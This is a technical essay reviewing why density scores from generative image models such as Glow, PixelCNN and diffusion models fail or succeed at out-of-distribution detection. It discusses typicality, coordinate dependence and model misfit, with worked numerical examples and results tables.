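Suppose we know the density p(x) of familiar inputs and the density u(x) of unfamiliar ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best test. Among all tests that wrongly flag a given share of familiar inputs, the one that catches the most unfamiliar inputs flags those with the highest likelihood ratio:

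r(x) = u(x) / p(x)

The designer of a detector usually doesn't know u(x). If unfamiliar inputs could be anywhere, one option is to assume they are spread uniformly over the input space, so that u(x) is a constant c. The ratio is then c/p(x), so flagging inputs with a high ratio is the same as flagging inputs with a low density.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit Bishop with this result for a single decision threshold and extend it to the AUROC. The AUROC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks inputs, and 1/p(x) gives the same order as the likelihood ratio, so no other detector can have a higher AUROC if the assumption holds and p(x) is exact. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes the equivalent point that the true density ranks inputs exactly as the best possible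 classifier would when separating the training data from uniform noise.

The argument needs only that the ratio falls as p(x) rises, so the unfamiliar source doesn't have to be uniform. It could also be a flattened version of the familiar source, with density proportional to p(x)^(1/T) for some T above 1. If T is below 1, the unfamiliar source is sharpened instead, and the ratio rises with p(x). The best test would then flag the inputs with the highest density, which makes a detector that flags low density the worst possible one.

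It is also odd to assume that novel images are uniformly distributed. An image with uniformly random pixel values looks like television static, as does almost every point in the space of possible images. The theorem therefore shows that density is the best way to tell photographs from static, but a camera pointed at something new produces another photograph. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) raises this problem when it asks whether artificial examples from a non-uniform distribution could represent novel data better.

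### House numbers and handwritten digits

The experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues changed opinion about density as a detector. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They also trained it on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST digits. The last column here converts their averages into bits for a whole image:

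| Training data | Test data | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey image | 0.589 | 1,809 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 | 48,455 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 | 6,319 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 | 989 |

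A compressor based on the CIFAR-10 model would need about 3,300 fewer bits for a house number than for a new photograph like those in its training data. With the clothing model, a digit would need about 880 fewer bits than a garment. The whole range of scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few unusual images could not have caused these results. Choi and Jang independently found the same failure with Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the same year.

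The model gives random pixels a very low density, as we would expect from the theorem. Density fails as a detector on inputs that have unfamiliar content but still look like ordinary pictures.

The likelihood ratio also favours the correct model. Glow trained on SVHN encodes a house number in about 1,000 fewer bits than Glow trained on CIFAR-10 does. Anyone who knew that the unfamiliar inputs would be house numbers could therefore recognise them by comparing the two models. The density under the CIFAR-10 model is misleading only when used without that comparison.

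A model trained on celebrity faces also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to its training data. A model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to house numbers and, by a smaller margin, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. But a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to its training data, and a model trained on digits gave lower likelihoods to clothing. A detector could therefore pass a test on one pair of datasets and fail completely when their roles were swapped.

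### Ruling out the architecture

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure on both pairs of datasets in a VAE and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive image model. These models compute likelihood in very different ways, so a peculiarity of flows can't be the whole explanation.

They still examined flows more closely, because a flow's log density is exact and has two separate parts:

ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

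Here f turns an image into noise, p_z is the density of that noise, usually a Gaussian, and the second term corrects for the change in volume. For house numbers, the noise term was slightly lower than for CIFAR-10, as a detector needs, but the volume term was much higher, so the sum was higher too.

The volume term therefore looked like the cause, so Nalisnick and colleagues tested it by training a version of Glow in which the volume change is the same for every image. House numbers still had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images. Only the noise term can differ between images in this version, so the volume term could not be the cause.

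Stopping training early would not have helped either, because in the original Glow, images of house numbers scored better than CIFAR-10 photographs throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five models with different starting weights left the gap almost unchanged.

### A narrow distribution inside a wide one

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the data. They approximated the log density by a quadratic around the average image, which they assumed to be the same for both datasets. If each pixel value is treated separately, the difference between the two average log-likelihoods is roughly

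average for unfamiliar − average for familiar ≈ ½ Σ hᵢ (vᵢ − sᵢ)

where vᵢ is the variance of pixel value i in the unfamiliar data, sᵢ is its variance in the training data, and hᵢ is the curvature of the log density. In the constant-volume version of Glow, the curvature is negative or zero whatever weights the network learns. Unfamiliar images with less variance than the training data should therefore score higher.

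The house-number images in SVHN have less variance than the images in CIFAR-10. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, the variances summed over all 1,024 pixels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three colour channels, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller spread.

This can happen even with an exact model. Suppose familiar images consist of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, and unfamiliar ones have the same mean but 18% less variance, roughly the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The true density of the familiar source is then higher for the unfamiliar image in over 99.9999% of comparisons, which gives an AUROC of almost exactly 0. If we exchange the two sources, the AUROC is almost exactly 1, so the failure is one-way, as in the experiments.

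Other results support this explanation. ImageNet has the highest variance of the datasets compared, which fits the finding that the ImageNet model scores the CIFAR datasets and SVHN higher than ImageNet itself. Reducing the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving every pixel value towards mid-grey also raised their likelihood.

The formula predicts the direction of the gap better than its size. A model that treated each pixel value as an independent Gaussian, with the means and variances of CIFAR-10, would assign house numbers a log-likelihood about 385 bits per image higher than CIFAR-10 images, which is 12% of Glow's gap. Much of the rest probably comes from how neighbouring pixels vary together, which this calculation ignores. The analysis also applies only to constant-volume flows, and the two datasets' means differ by up to just under 38 brightness levels at a single position.

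Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, suspect that the maximum-likelihood objective is at fault, and not only the variance of the datasets. They blended pairs of real images from different classes and measured the likelihood of the blends under flow models. The blends were more likely than real images on CIFAR-10, but far less likely on MNIST.

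The variance explanation explains only one of the two results. An even blend of two independent images has the same mean as the originals but half the variance, so it should score higher on both datasets. The MNIST result is probably different because digits are mostly black and white, and blending creates greys that are rare in the training data. Low variance therefore doesn't guarantee a high likelihood, and a quadratic approximation can miss features of the data that a flow learns.

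The case against the objective is that little of the likelihood depends on what a picture shows. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves a compressor at most 3.3 bits, out of more than 10,000 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A model can therefore reach an excellent likelihood while learning almost nothing about classes. Fetaya and colleagues trained a flow with a separate density for each class, and it classified 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. But an image's likelihood with the wrong label was too close to its likelihood with the right one for the mismatch to stand out as unusual. A difference of about 20 bits makes such a classifier 99.999% certain, but likelihoods vary far more than that between images.

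These results are consistent with the suspicion of Nalisnick and colleagues that the models capture low-level statistics better than content. They don't show whether density fails as a detector because the fitted density is inaccurate or because density would be the wrong score even for an exact model.

### Density of learned features

Järve and colleagues defend density but not its use on pixels. They point out that the ranking by density depends on the coordinates. Suppose a source produces squares whose side x lies between 0 and 1, with density 1.5√x, so the largest squares have the highest density. If we describe the same squares by area, the density of a square with side x becomes 0.75/√x, and a detector based on density would rank the squares in the opposite order.

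The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But a source that is uniform in side length is not uniform in area, so choosing the coordinates in which unfamiliar inputs are uniform means assuming where those inputs fall. Uniformity may be a more reasonable assumption for features that describe an image's content than for pixels.

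To test this, Järve and colleagues took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each classifier turns an image into 512 numbers just before it chooses a label. They trained a diffusion model on these features and calculated the features' log-likelihood with the related differential equation. They compared the results with those of six leading detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark that supplies standard datasets and trained classifiers. All six used the same classifiers and no examples of unfamiliar images.

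OpenOOD separates unfamiliar images that resemble the training data (near) from those that differ more (far). For CIFAR-10, the near group includes CIFAR-100, and the far group includes house numbers, digits and textures. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood of features | Noise term only | Class-based score | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.906 |
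| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.809 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.939 |

The noise term is the density at the point the features reach when the equation maps them to pure noise. It leaves out the volume change along the way.

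On the pair of datasets that had discredited density, the likelihood of the features is now usually higher for familiar photographs than for house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it separates the two with an AUROC of 0.933. The detector is still far from perfect, since holding one kind of error to 5% leaves the other at 26%.

Järve and colleagues say that their likelihoods match the state of the art. This is fair for CIFAR-10, where the likelihoods come within about three points of the best rival method. They are further behind on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-200 they do little better than chance when the unfamiliar images are close to the training data.

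One possible reason is that the diffusion model fits the ImageNet-200 features badly. Järve and colleagues suggest that it needed more capacity or longer training. A simple Gaussian that ignored correlations between the features did better, scoring 0.709 for near and 0.772 for far images. On CIFAR-10 the Gaussian did much worse than the diffusion model, scoring 0.692 and 0.754. A better density estimate can evidently improve detection, but nobody has shown in this setting that a larger model would close the gap on ImageNet-200.

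The class-based score, which isn't a density, held up much better there. It takes the classifier's five most probable labels, conditions the diffusion model on each in turn, and measures how well the model predicts the noise in heavily noised features. An image counts as familiar if one label gives clearly better predictions than the others. The score therefore directly uses the class information that contributes little to the likelihood of pixels. Conditioning the likelihood itself on the class made almost no difference on the CIFAR datasets and slightly lowered the AUROC on ImageNet-200.

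These experiments show that density can work for realistic unfamiliar images. They don't show why, because Järve and colleagues did not train the same kind of model on pixels for comparison. Their theorem also still assumes that unfamiliar inputs are uniform in the chosen coordinates. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation can always make these inputs uniform, but finding it would require knowing where they fall, and the uniform assumption was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

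Fitting the density model to features also makes the check less independent of the classifier. Bishop's density model used the inputs, so it could detect something unusual that the network did not use. A density model fitted to features has only the information the classifier has kept. If the classifier turns an unfamiliar object into nearly the same 512 numbers as a familiar one, no density model trained on those numbers can tell the two apart.

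## The argument that density is the wrong score

Some researchers blame the score rather than the fitted model, arguing that even a perfect density model can make a poor detector. Nobody has such a model for photographs, so these researchers use simple sources whose densities can be written down exactly, and show that density can still rank inputs badly.

### Where a Gaussian's samples lie

Suppose a source draws D = 3,072 independent values from a standard Gaussian, as many values as a CIFAR-10 photograph has. Its log density is

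ln p(x) = −(D/2) ln 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where every value is 0. But the square of each value averages 1, so ‖x‖² is usually close to 3,072 and a typical sample lies about 55 units out. More than 99.9% of samples fall between 53 and 58. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, yet the source never produces anything near it.

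This happens because a thin shell twice as far from the centre has 2³⁰⁷¹ times the volume. Between distances of 1 and 2, the density falls by a factor of about 4.5, so the outer shell holds far more probability. Further out, the density falls faster, and the two effects balance at a distance of about 55.

Samples land in a region that information theorists call the typical set. It contains the inputs for which −ln p(x) is close to its average, which is the entropy of the source. *StressDream* (2026) describes typicality in terms of probability mass rather than density.

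In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that image models behave in the same way. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, but never generates anything that looks like a house number. A model trained on images of clothing gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it never generates. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that seeks out high density in diffusion models. It produced cartoon-like drawings or blurry images even when the training data contained none. Ordinary samplers don't produce such images.

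### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Their test works on a batch of M inputs:

1. Average −ln p(x) over the training images to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M held-out familiar images and record how far each batch's average lies from that estimate. Set the threshold so that 99% of these batches pass.
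3. Flag a new batch if its average lies further away than the threshold in either direction.

With Glow, the test flagged these shares of unfamiliar batches, while wrongly flagging at most 2% of familiar ones:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
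| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test does better than density on the pairs of datasets where density had failed. But it works best when it is given several inputs from the same source at once, and many detectors have to classify inputs one at a time.

The test also fails on some pairs of datasets. With models trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each batch contained 150 images. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost the same likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. The result can also depend on the model. When models were trained on images of clothing and tested on images of letters, the test flagged 99% of two-image batches with a VAE, but only 1% of 25-image batches with PixelCNN.

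The Gaussian example makes the test look easier than it is. In that example, the log densities of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. Unfamiliar inputs with 18% less variance score about 276 nats higher, so a single one would stand out by seven standard deviations. Scores for photographs are less uniform. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) found that an image's probability varies significantly with its content. A follow-up, *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), scored 50,000 ImageNet test images and found a second peak at high probability, consisting of greyscale images. These images belong to the dataset, so a test that flags unusually high densities must either flag them or accept a wide range of scores.

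Nalisnick and colleagues got much better detection when they estimated the entropy in the test's first step from training images rather than from the model's own samples. The two estimates would agree if the model fit the data exactly, so evidently it did not.

Even with an exact model, an input can have a typical density without being a typical sample. In the Gaussian example, suppose all 3,072 values equal 1. Then ‖x‖² is exactly 3,072, its expected value, so the input passes the test. But the average of the values in a real sample has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.018, so an average of 1 is 55 standard deviations from the mean.

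*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that typicality is as subjective as density. The centre of a distribution is highly atypical if we judge inputs by their distance from it, but perfectly typical if we judge them by their average value. *StressDream* describes a typical sample as one that matches expectations on a collection of statistics, but someone still has to choose those statistics.

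### Reordering densities by changing coordinates

A second objection applies even in one dimension. Ranking squares by density can give opposite orders depending on whether we record their side or their area. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) generalise this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input is normal or anomalous should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions we use. An ideal classifier meets this condition, because recoding an image without losing information doesn't change what it shows.

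Density doesn't meet it. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of variable, the new density is

p_Z(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises it. The cumulative distribution function F gives an extreme case. F(x) is the probability that a sample is no larger than x, and its slope at x is p(x). With z = F(x), the new density is p(x)/p(x), which is 1 everywhere.

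For a standard Gaussian, this change moves 0 to 0.5, 3 to 0.9987 and 6 to 0.999999999. The original density at 0 is about 66 million times the density at 6, but the new densities are equal. The typicality test also fails, because every input now has exactly the average log density. In higher dimensions, the same method works one coordinate at a time, using each coordinate's distribution given the earlier ones.

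A change of variable can also reverse a ranking by density. Suppose 90% of the probability is spread evenly over [0, 1] and 10% evenly over [1, 2], so the densities are 0.9 and 0.1. Stretching the first interval to length 18 lowers its density to 0.05, while the second stays at 0.1. The common inputs now have the lower density, although the probability of drawing one is still 90%.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any densities we choose, even if it replaces only one coordinate. The proof requires the source's density to be above zero everywhere and the chosen densities to stay above some positive minimum. They defend the first condition by pointing out that even slight Gaussian noise makes two sources overlap. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the sources don't overlap, and so blame the fitted model.

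Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, for example by training a network to turn data into a standard Gaussian, limits this freedom. Le Lan and Dinh show that this isn't enough in two or more dimensions. For any two inputs, there is a change of variables that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Their construction first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two inputs. The distribution stays uniform because the rotation fades to nothing at the region's edge and preserves volume. Undoing the first step then restores the original distribution.

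They also give an example in ordinary pixel space. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with sides of 10 units. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, each confined to a cube with sides of 1 unit. White and black then have the same density, about 0.001, because black is a thousand times as probable but spread over a thousand times the volume. A density detector flags only the dark grey pixels, although the white ones stand out to the eye. This is a weaker objection to density than it looks, since dark grey is ten times rarer than white, but it does show that density and visual judgement can disagree about which inputs are strange.

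Part of this problem doesn't arise for text, because a string has a probability rather than a density. But Le Lan and Dinh note that the result still depends on arbitrary choices about which inputs count as distinct, such as how to divide text into tokens.

### Whether pixels are the natural coordinates

The obvious reply is that nobody scrambles images before scoring them. Pixel values are the standard description of an image, and they are the natural one for some tasks, such as compression. Using them also makes sense when detecting random corruption, because corrupted values could plausibly fall anywhere from 0 to 255, and density is the best score in that case.

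The reply is much weaker when the unfamiliar inputs are new objects, which don't spread evenly over pixel values. The pixel scale is also an engineering choice. Image files usually store something close to the 1/2.2 power of the light's intensity, which gives dark shades more of the scale. If they stored the intensity directly, the log-density of an image with 1% of the maximum brightness everywhere would rise by about 3.6 bits per dimension relative to that of a white image. The gap between house numbers and photographs in Glow's scores was only 1.1. These two images are extreme, but they show that an ordinary choice of file format can matter as much as the effect researchers were trying to explain.

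Le Lan and Dinh's complaint is that most users of density never state the assumptions behind their choice of coordinates.

### The missing alternative

Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs the likelihood ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs. The density p(x) alone does not determine this ratio.

In their example, familiar numbers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags large numbers. A detector that uses only the true density of familiar numbers flags numbers far from 0 in either direction. It gives −2.5 and 2.5 the same score, although the ratio is about 20 at 2.5 and 0.001 at −2.5.

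We can calculate what this costs. Draw a familiar number x and an unfamiliar number y. The best detector ranks them correctly if y − x is positive. This difference has mean 2 and variance 2, so the probability is Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The true density ranks them correctly if |y| is greater than |x|, which happens when y − x and y + x have the same sign. The sum has the same distribution as the difference and is independent of it, so the AUROC is

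0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

Now suppose the model is a Gaussian with the right variance but the wrong mean. Moving the mean to the left makes the model a worse description of the familiar numbers but a better detector, and its AUROC approaches 0.921. The last column shows what happens if the unfamiliar numbers are centred at −2 instead:

| Model's mean | Forward KL (nats) | AUROC, unfamiliar mean 2 | AUROC, unfamiliar mean −2 |
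|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.907 | 0.719 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 | 0.081 |

The wrong models detect unfamiliar numbers better than the exact density only when someone has shifted them in the right direction, which requires knowing where the unfamiliar numbers are. If those numbers are equally likely to be on either side, the exact density gives the best possible ranking. The example proves that a better density model can be a worse detector, but it doesn't give a better method to someone who knows nothing about the unfamiliar numbers.

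Li and colleagues found the same conflict in larger models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to an image classifier's features for ImageNet. As they replaced the fitted covariance with a trivial one, the likelihood of familiar images fell, but detection of images from other classes steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP, another normalizing flow, in several sizes on celebrity faces and tested it on CIFAR-10. Detection was poor in the models with the lowest likelihoods, but beyond a certain point it got worse as likelihood improved.

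Their third test used a Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet. They scored images by its training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. This score did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately even though it had never been trained on that collection.

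None of these models is exact, so the tests can't show how well a perfect density would detect unfamiliar data. They do show that a model's likelihood on familiar data doesn't reliably predict how well it does this. A more complex model can also detect better than a simple one. On CIFAR-10 features, Järve and colleagues detected unfamiliar images much better with a diffusion model than with a simple Gaussian.

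Another of Li and colleagues' examples does concern an exact model. In it, half of the familiar animals are dogs, divided equally among 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, divided equally among 10. A model that gives each breed its true probability rates any one dog breed as 100 times less likely than any one cat breed. This difference is irrelevant if the user wants to detect other species. A model of two categories would be more useful for that, but choosing the categories requires knowing which differences matter.

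### Partly trained models

If better density estimates don't always give better detectors, training for longer might sometimes make a detector worse. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) trained Glow for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) and also tested it at earlier points. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 and used traffic signs as the unfamiliar images, likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.631 after 50 epochs and 0.550 after 250.

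Most of their results use a different score, based on how strongly an input would change the parameters in each layer if the model trained on it. An input is unusual if these changes differ in size from those that familiar inputs cause. These are some of the AUROCs for single images:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Partly trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (10 epochs) | 0.924 |
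| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.865 (100 epochs) | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.541 (100 epochs) | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.589 (100 epochs) | 0.700 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.895 (40 epochs) | 0.999 |

Partial training helped in the first three rows and hurt in the last two. Across all the pairs of datasets tested, many of the differences were negligible.

Early stopping can help with some scores and datasets, but it does not repair the original failure. In the 2018 experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues, which used likelihood on a different pair of datasets, stopping early would not have helped to detect house numbers. The improvement for house numbers in the table comes from the score based on parameter changes. Likelihood improves slightly on traffic signs but remains a poor detector.

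Montazeran and Köthe explain the gains partly with the same mathematics as Li and colleagues. A model whose density is proportional to the ratio of the familiar data's density to the unfamiliar data's would detect unfamiliar inputs better than the true density does. They don't show that partial training produces such a model, and it isn't obvious why it would, since training never uses the unfamiliar data. The best stopping point also ranged from 1 epoch to 150 across datasets, and a user without examples of unfamiliar inputs would have no clear way to choose it.

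## The argument that the fitted model is at fault

A source of animal and vehicle photographs would never produce a photograph of a house number, so its true density at a house number should be zero. Glow gives house numbers a higher density than the animal and vehicle photographs it was trained on, and the simplest explanation is that Glow's density estimate is wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) defend this explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* against the view that density is the wrong score.

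### Sources that overlap and sources that don't

The argument begins with a proof that no detector that reduces an input to a single score can beat guessing against every possible unfamiliar source. Suppose familiar inputs are pairs of numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian, so that the density depends only on a pair's distance from the origin. An unfamiliar source could draw the same pairs but move each one to the diagonal line where both numbers are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. The densities don't change, so even the exact density gives an AUROC of 0.5. The typicality test fails too, because it uses only the density. A detector that checked whether the two numbers were equal would catch this source but miss others.

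Anyone who claims that a detector works must therefore say which unfamiliar sources they mean. Zhang and colleagues focus on whether the unfamiliar source ever produces inputs that the familiar one could also produce. If it does, no detector is perfect, and a wrong model can detect better than the true density. To demonstrate this with a known density, they used a published Glow model of CIFAR-10 as the familiar source. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples and stopped early. The smaller model fitted new samples worse than the exact density did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it separated them from celebrity faces better (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

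Li and colleagues treat results like this as a reason to give up density, whereas Zhang and colleagues doubt that the sources overlap. They find it implausible that nobody could perfectly separate house numbers from animals, or that a wrong model of the animals could do it better than a correct one. Their argument is weak because overlap guarantees only that the error rate is above zero, and the rate could still be too small to matter.

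If the familiar and unfamiliar sources don't overlap, the true density is positive at familiar inputs and zero at every unfamiliar one, so it separates them completely. Changing coordinates doesn't affect this, because an input that the familiar source can't produce has zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh's method of rearranging densities therefore can't give a house number a higher density than a photograph of a dog.

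Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test the assumption of no overlap, and Le Lan and Dinh object that slight noise makes any two sources overlap. But the density doesn't have to be exactly zero for the argument to work. Suppose the camera adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of two brightness levels, and a house number differs from every possible noise-free animal photograph by at least 20 levels per pixel value. The true density at the house number is then more than 200,000 bits below that of a typical photograph, while the density Glow assigns it is about 3,300 bits above.

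### Whether the typical set is special

Supporters of the typicality test argue that nearly all samples fall within a small set, so anything outside it is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues reply that many other small sets also contain nearly all the samples. Suppose each digit in a 100-digit sequence is independently 1 with a probability of 75% and otherwise 0. Typical sequences have about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones lies outside the typical set, although it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. If it replaces one of those sequences in the set, the set stays the same size and its total probability rises. By the same reasoning, the sequence that was removed would now be unfamiliar.

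A defender could answer that 100 ones is plainly a strange number of ones, but that answer again depends on the choice of statistic.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the typicality test often works, but argue that it does so by correcting for model error. If a model gives unfamiliar images too much density, their scores lie further from the training average than those of familiar images, so a two-sided test detects them.

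### How small an error is enough

A model can make this mistake and still be nearly perfect by other measures. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the familiar source is uniform over a million items, and the unfamiliar source is uniform over 10,000 others. The model puts 1% of its probability on the unfamiliar items. Each unfamiliar item then has probability one in a million, while each familiar item has 0.99 in a million. The log-likelihood of familiar data falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar items, 0.01% is enough to give each the same one-in-a-million probability, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001 nats. This is the same effect as in the sliver example, but with separate items instead of an interval.

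Glow's figures suggest an even smaller error. When trained on images of house numbers, Glow encodes a typical one in 6,319 bits, so house numbers are roughly equivalent to 2⁶³¹⁹ equally likely images. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a typical house number a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹, which would give all house numbers together a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. That model would almost never generate a house number, although it assigns each one about 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability of a typical photograph of an animal or vehicle.

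This also explains why further training may not help. Removing all the probability that the model assigns to images of house numbers would raise the likelihood of photographs like those it was trained on by far too little to measure.

### Local patterns that all images share

A model's likelihood on its training images doesn't determine which other images it gives high density. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proves that for any model with bounded density, there is another that gives the same density to every training image and an arbitrarily high density to any finite set of other images. The architecture and training procedure determine which of these models a developer gets.

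They examined flows such as Glow and RealNVP, which consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the values, a, unchanged and uses them to transform the rest, b:

b′ = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. The log density includes the sum of the s values, so training pushes them up. But a large scale also magnifies b + t(a), and the Gaussian at the end of the flow gives large values a low density. The layer can use a large scale without this penalty only if −t(a) is close to b. An image therefore has a high likelihood when the network can predict its hidden pixels from the visible ones.

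The usual layers in a flow hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and in almost any picture neighbouring pixels have similar colours. A flow trained on images of clothing easily predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. Pixels in large patches of a single colour, which are common in images of house numbers, are even easier to predict.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the whole top or bottom half of each image, which removes the neighbouring pixels. The flow still reconstructed the top half of a digit almost perfectly, although it had not been trained on digits. An earlier layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and a later layer recovered it.

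Narrowing the networks inside the layers makes both shortcuts harder, and it improved detection. Clothing then received higher likelihoods than digits, but a flow trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Replacing pixels with 1,792 features from an image classifier helped more. With RealNVP, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers rose from 0.060 to 0.733, and the AUROC for distinguishing faces from house numbers rose from 0.063 to 0.9999.

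The architectures can also be trained to avoid the mistake. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower that of digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing images barely changed, from −1,550 to −1,562. Two models can therefore fit the clothing about equally well even though one usually assigns digits a higher likelihood than clothing and the other assigns them a lower one.

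This remedy needs examples of the unfamiliar images, and it doesn't work for other kinds of unfamiliar images. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to accept CIFAR-10 photographs and reject faces, it still assigned images of house numbers about the same likelihood as the photographs.

### Why simple images score high

Shared local patterns explain why unfamiliar images get any substantial density, but not why the failure usually runs from complex training data to simple test data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the direction with a standard identity. Let q be the density of the fitted model Q, and u the density of the unfamiliar source U. For any input x,

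ln q(x) = ln u(x) − ln [u(x) / q(x)]

Averaging both sides over inputs from U gives

E_U[ln q(x)] = −H(U) − KL(U||Q)

where H(U) is the entropy of U. The same identity holds for the familiar source P, so unfamiliar inputs have the higher average score whenever

H(U) + KL(U||Q) < H(P) + KL(P||Q)

The entropies of the sources don't depend on the model. If unfamiliar images are simple enough, their low entropy can outweigh a large mismatch with the model.

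We can put rough numbers on this for Glow. The entropy of house numbers is at most 6,319 bits, because a model can encode them in that many. The CIFAR-10 model takes 7,339 bits to encode them, so the mismatch adds at least 1,020. It would have to add about 3,300 more before house numbers scored as low as the CIFAR-10 photographs, which take 10,641. Under a model of house numbers, by contrast, animal photographs score low both because they are complex and because they don't match the model.

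Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem present this as a way that even an exact model can fail, which supports the rival view. If the model is exact, however, KL(U||Q) becomes KL(U||P), which is infinite when the sources don't overlap. They acknowledge that the finite scores of real models therefore suggest that poor fit is part of the problem. This is weak evidence, though, because a flow that ends in a Gaussian gives every image a positive density whatever it learned.

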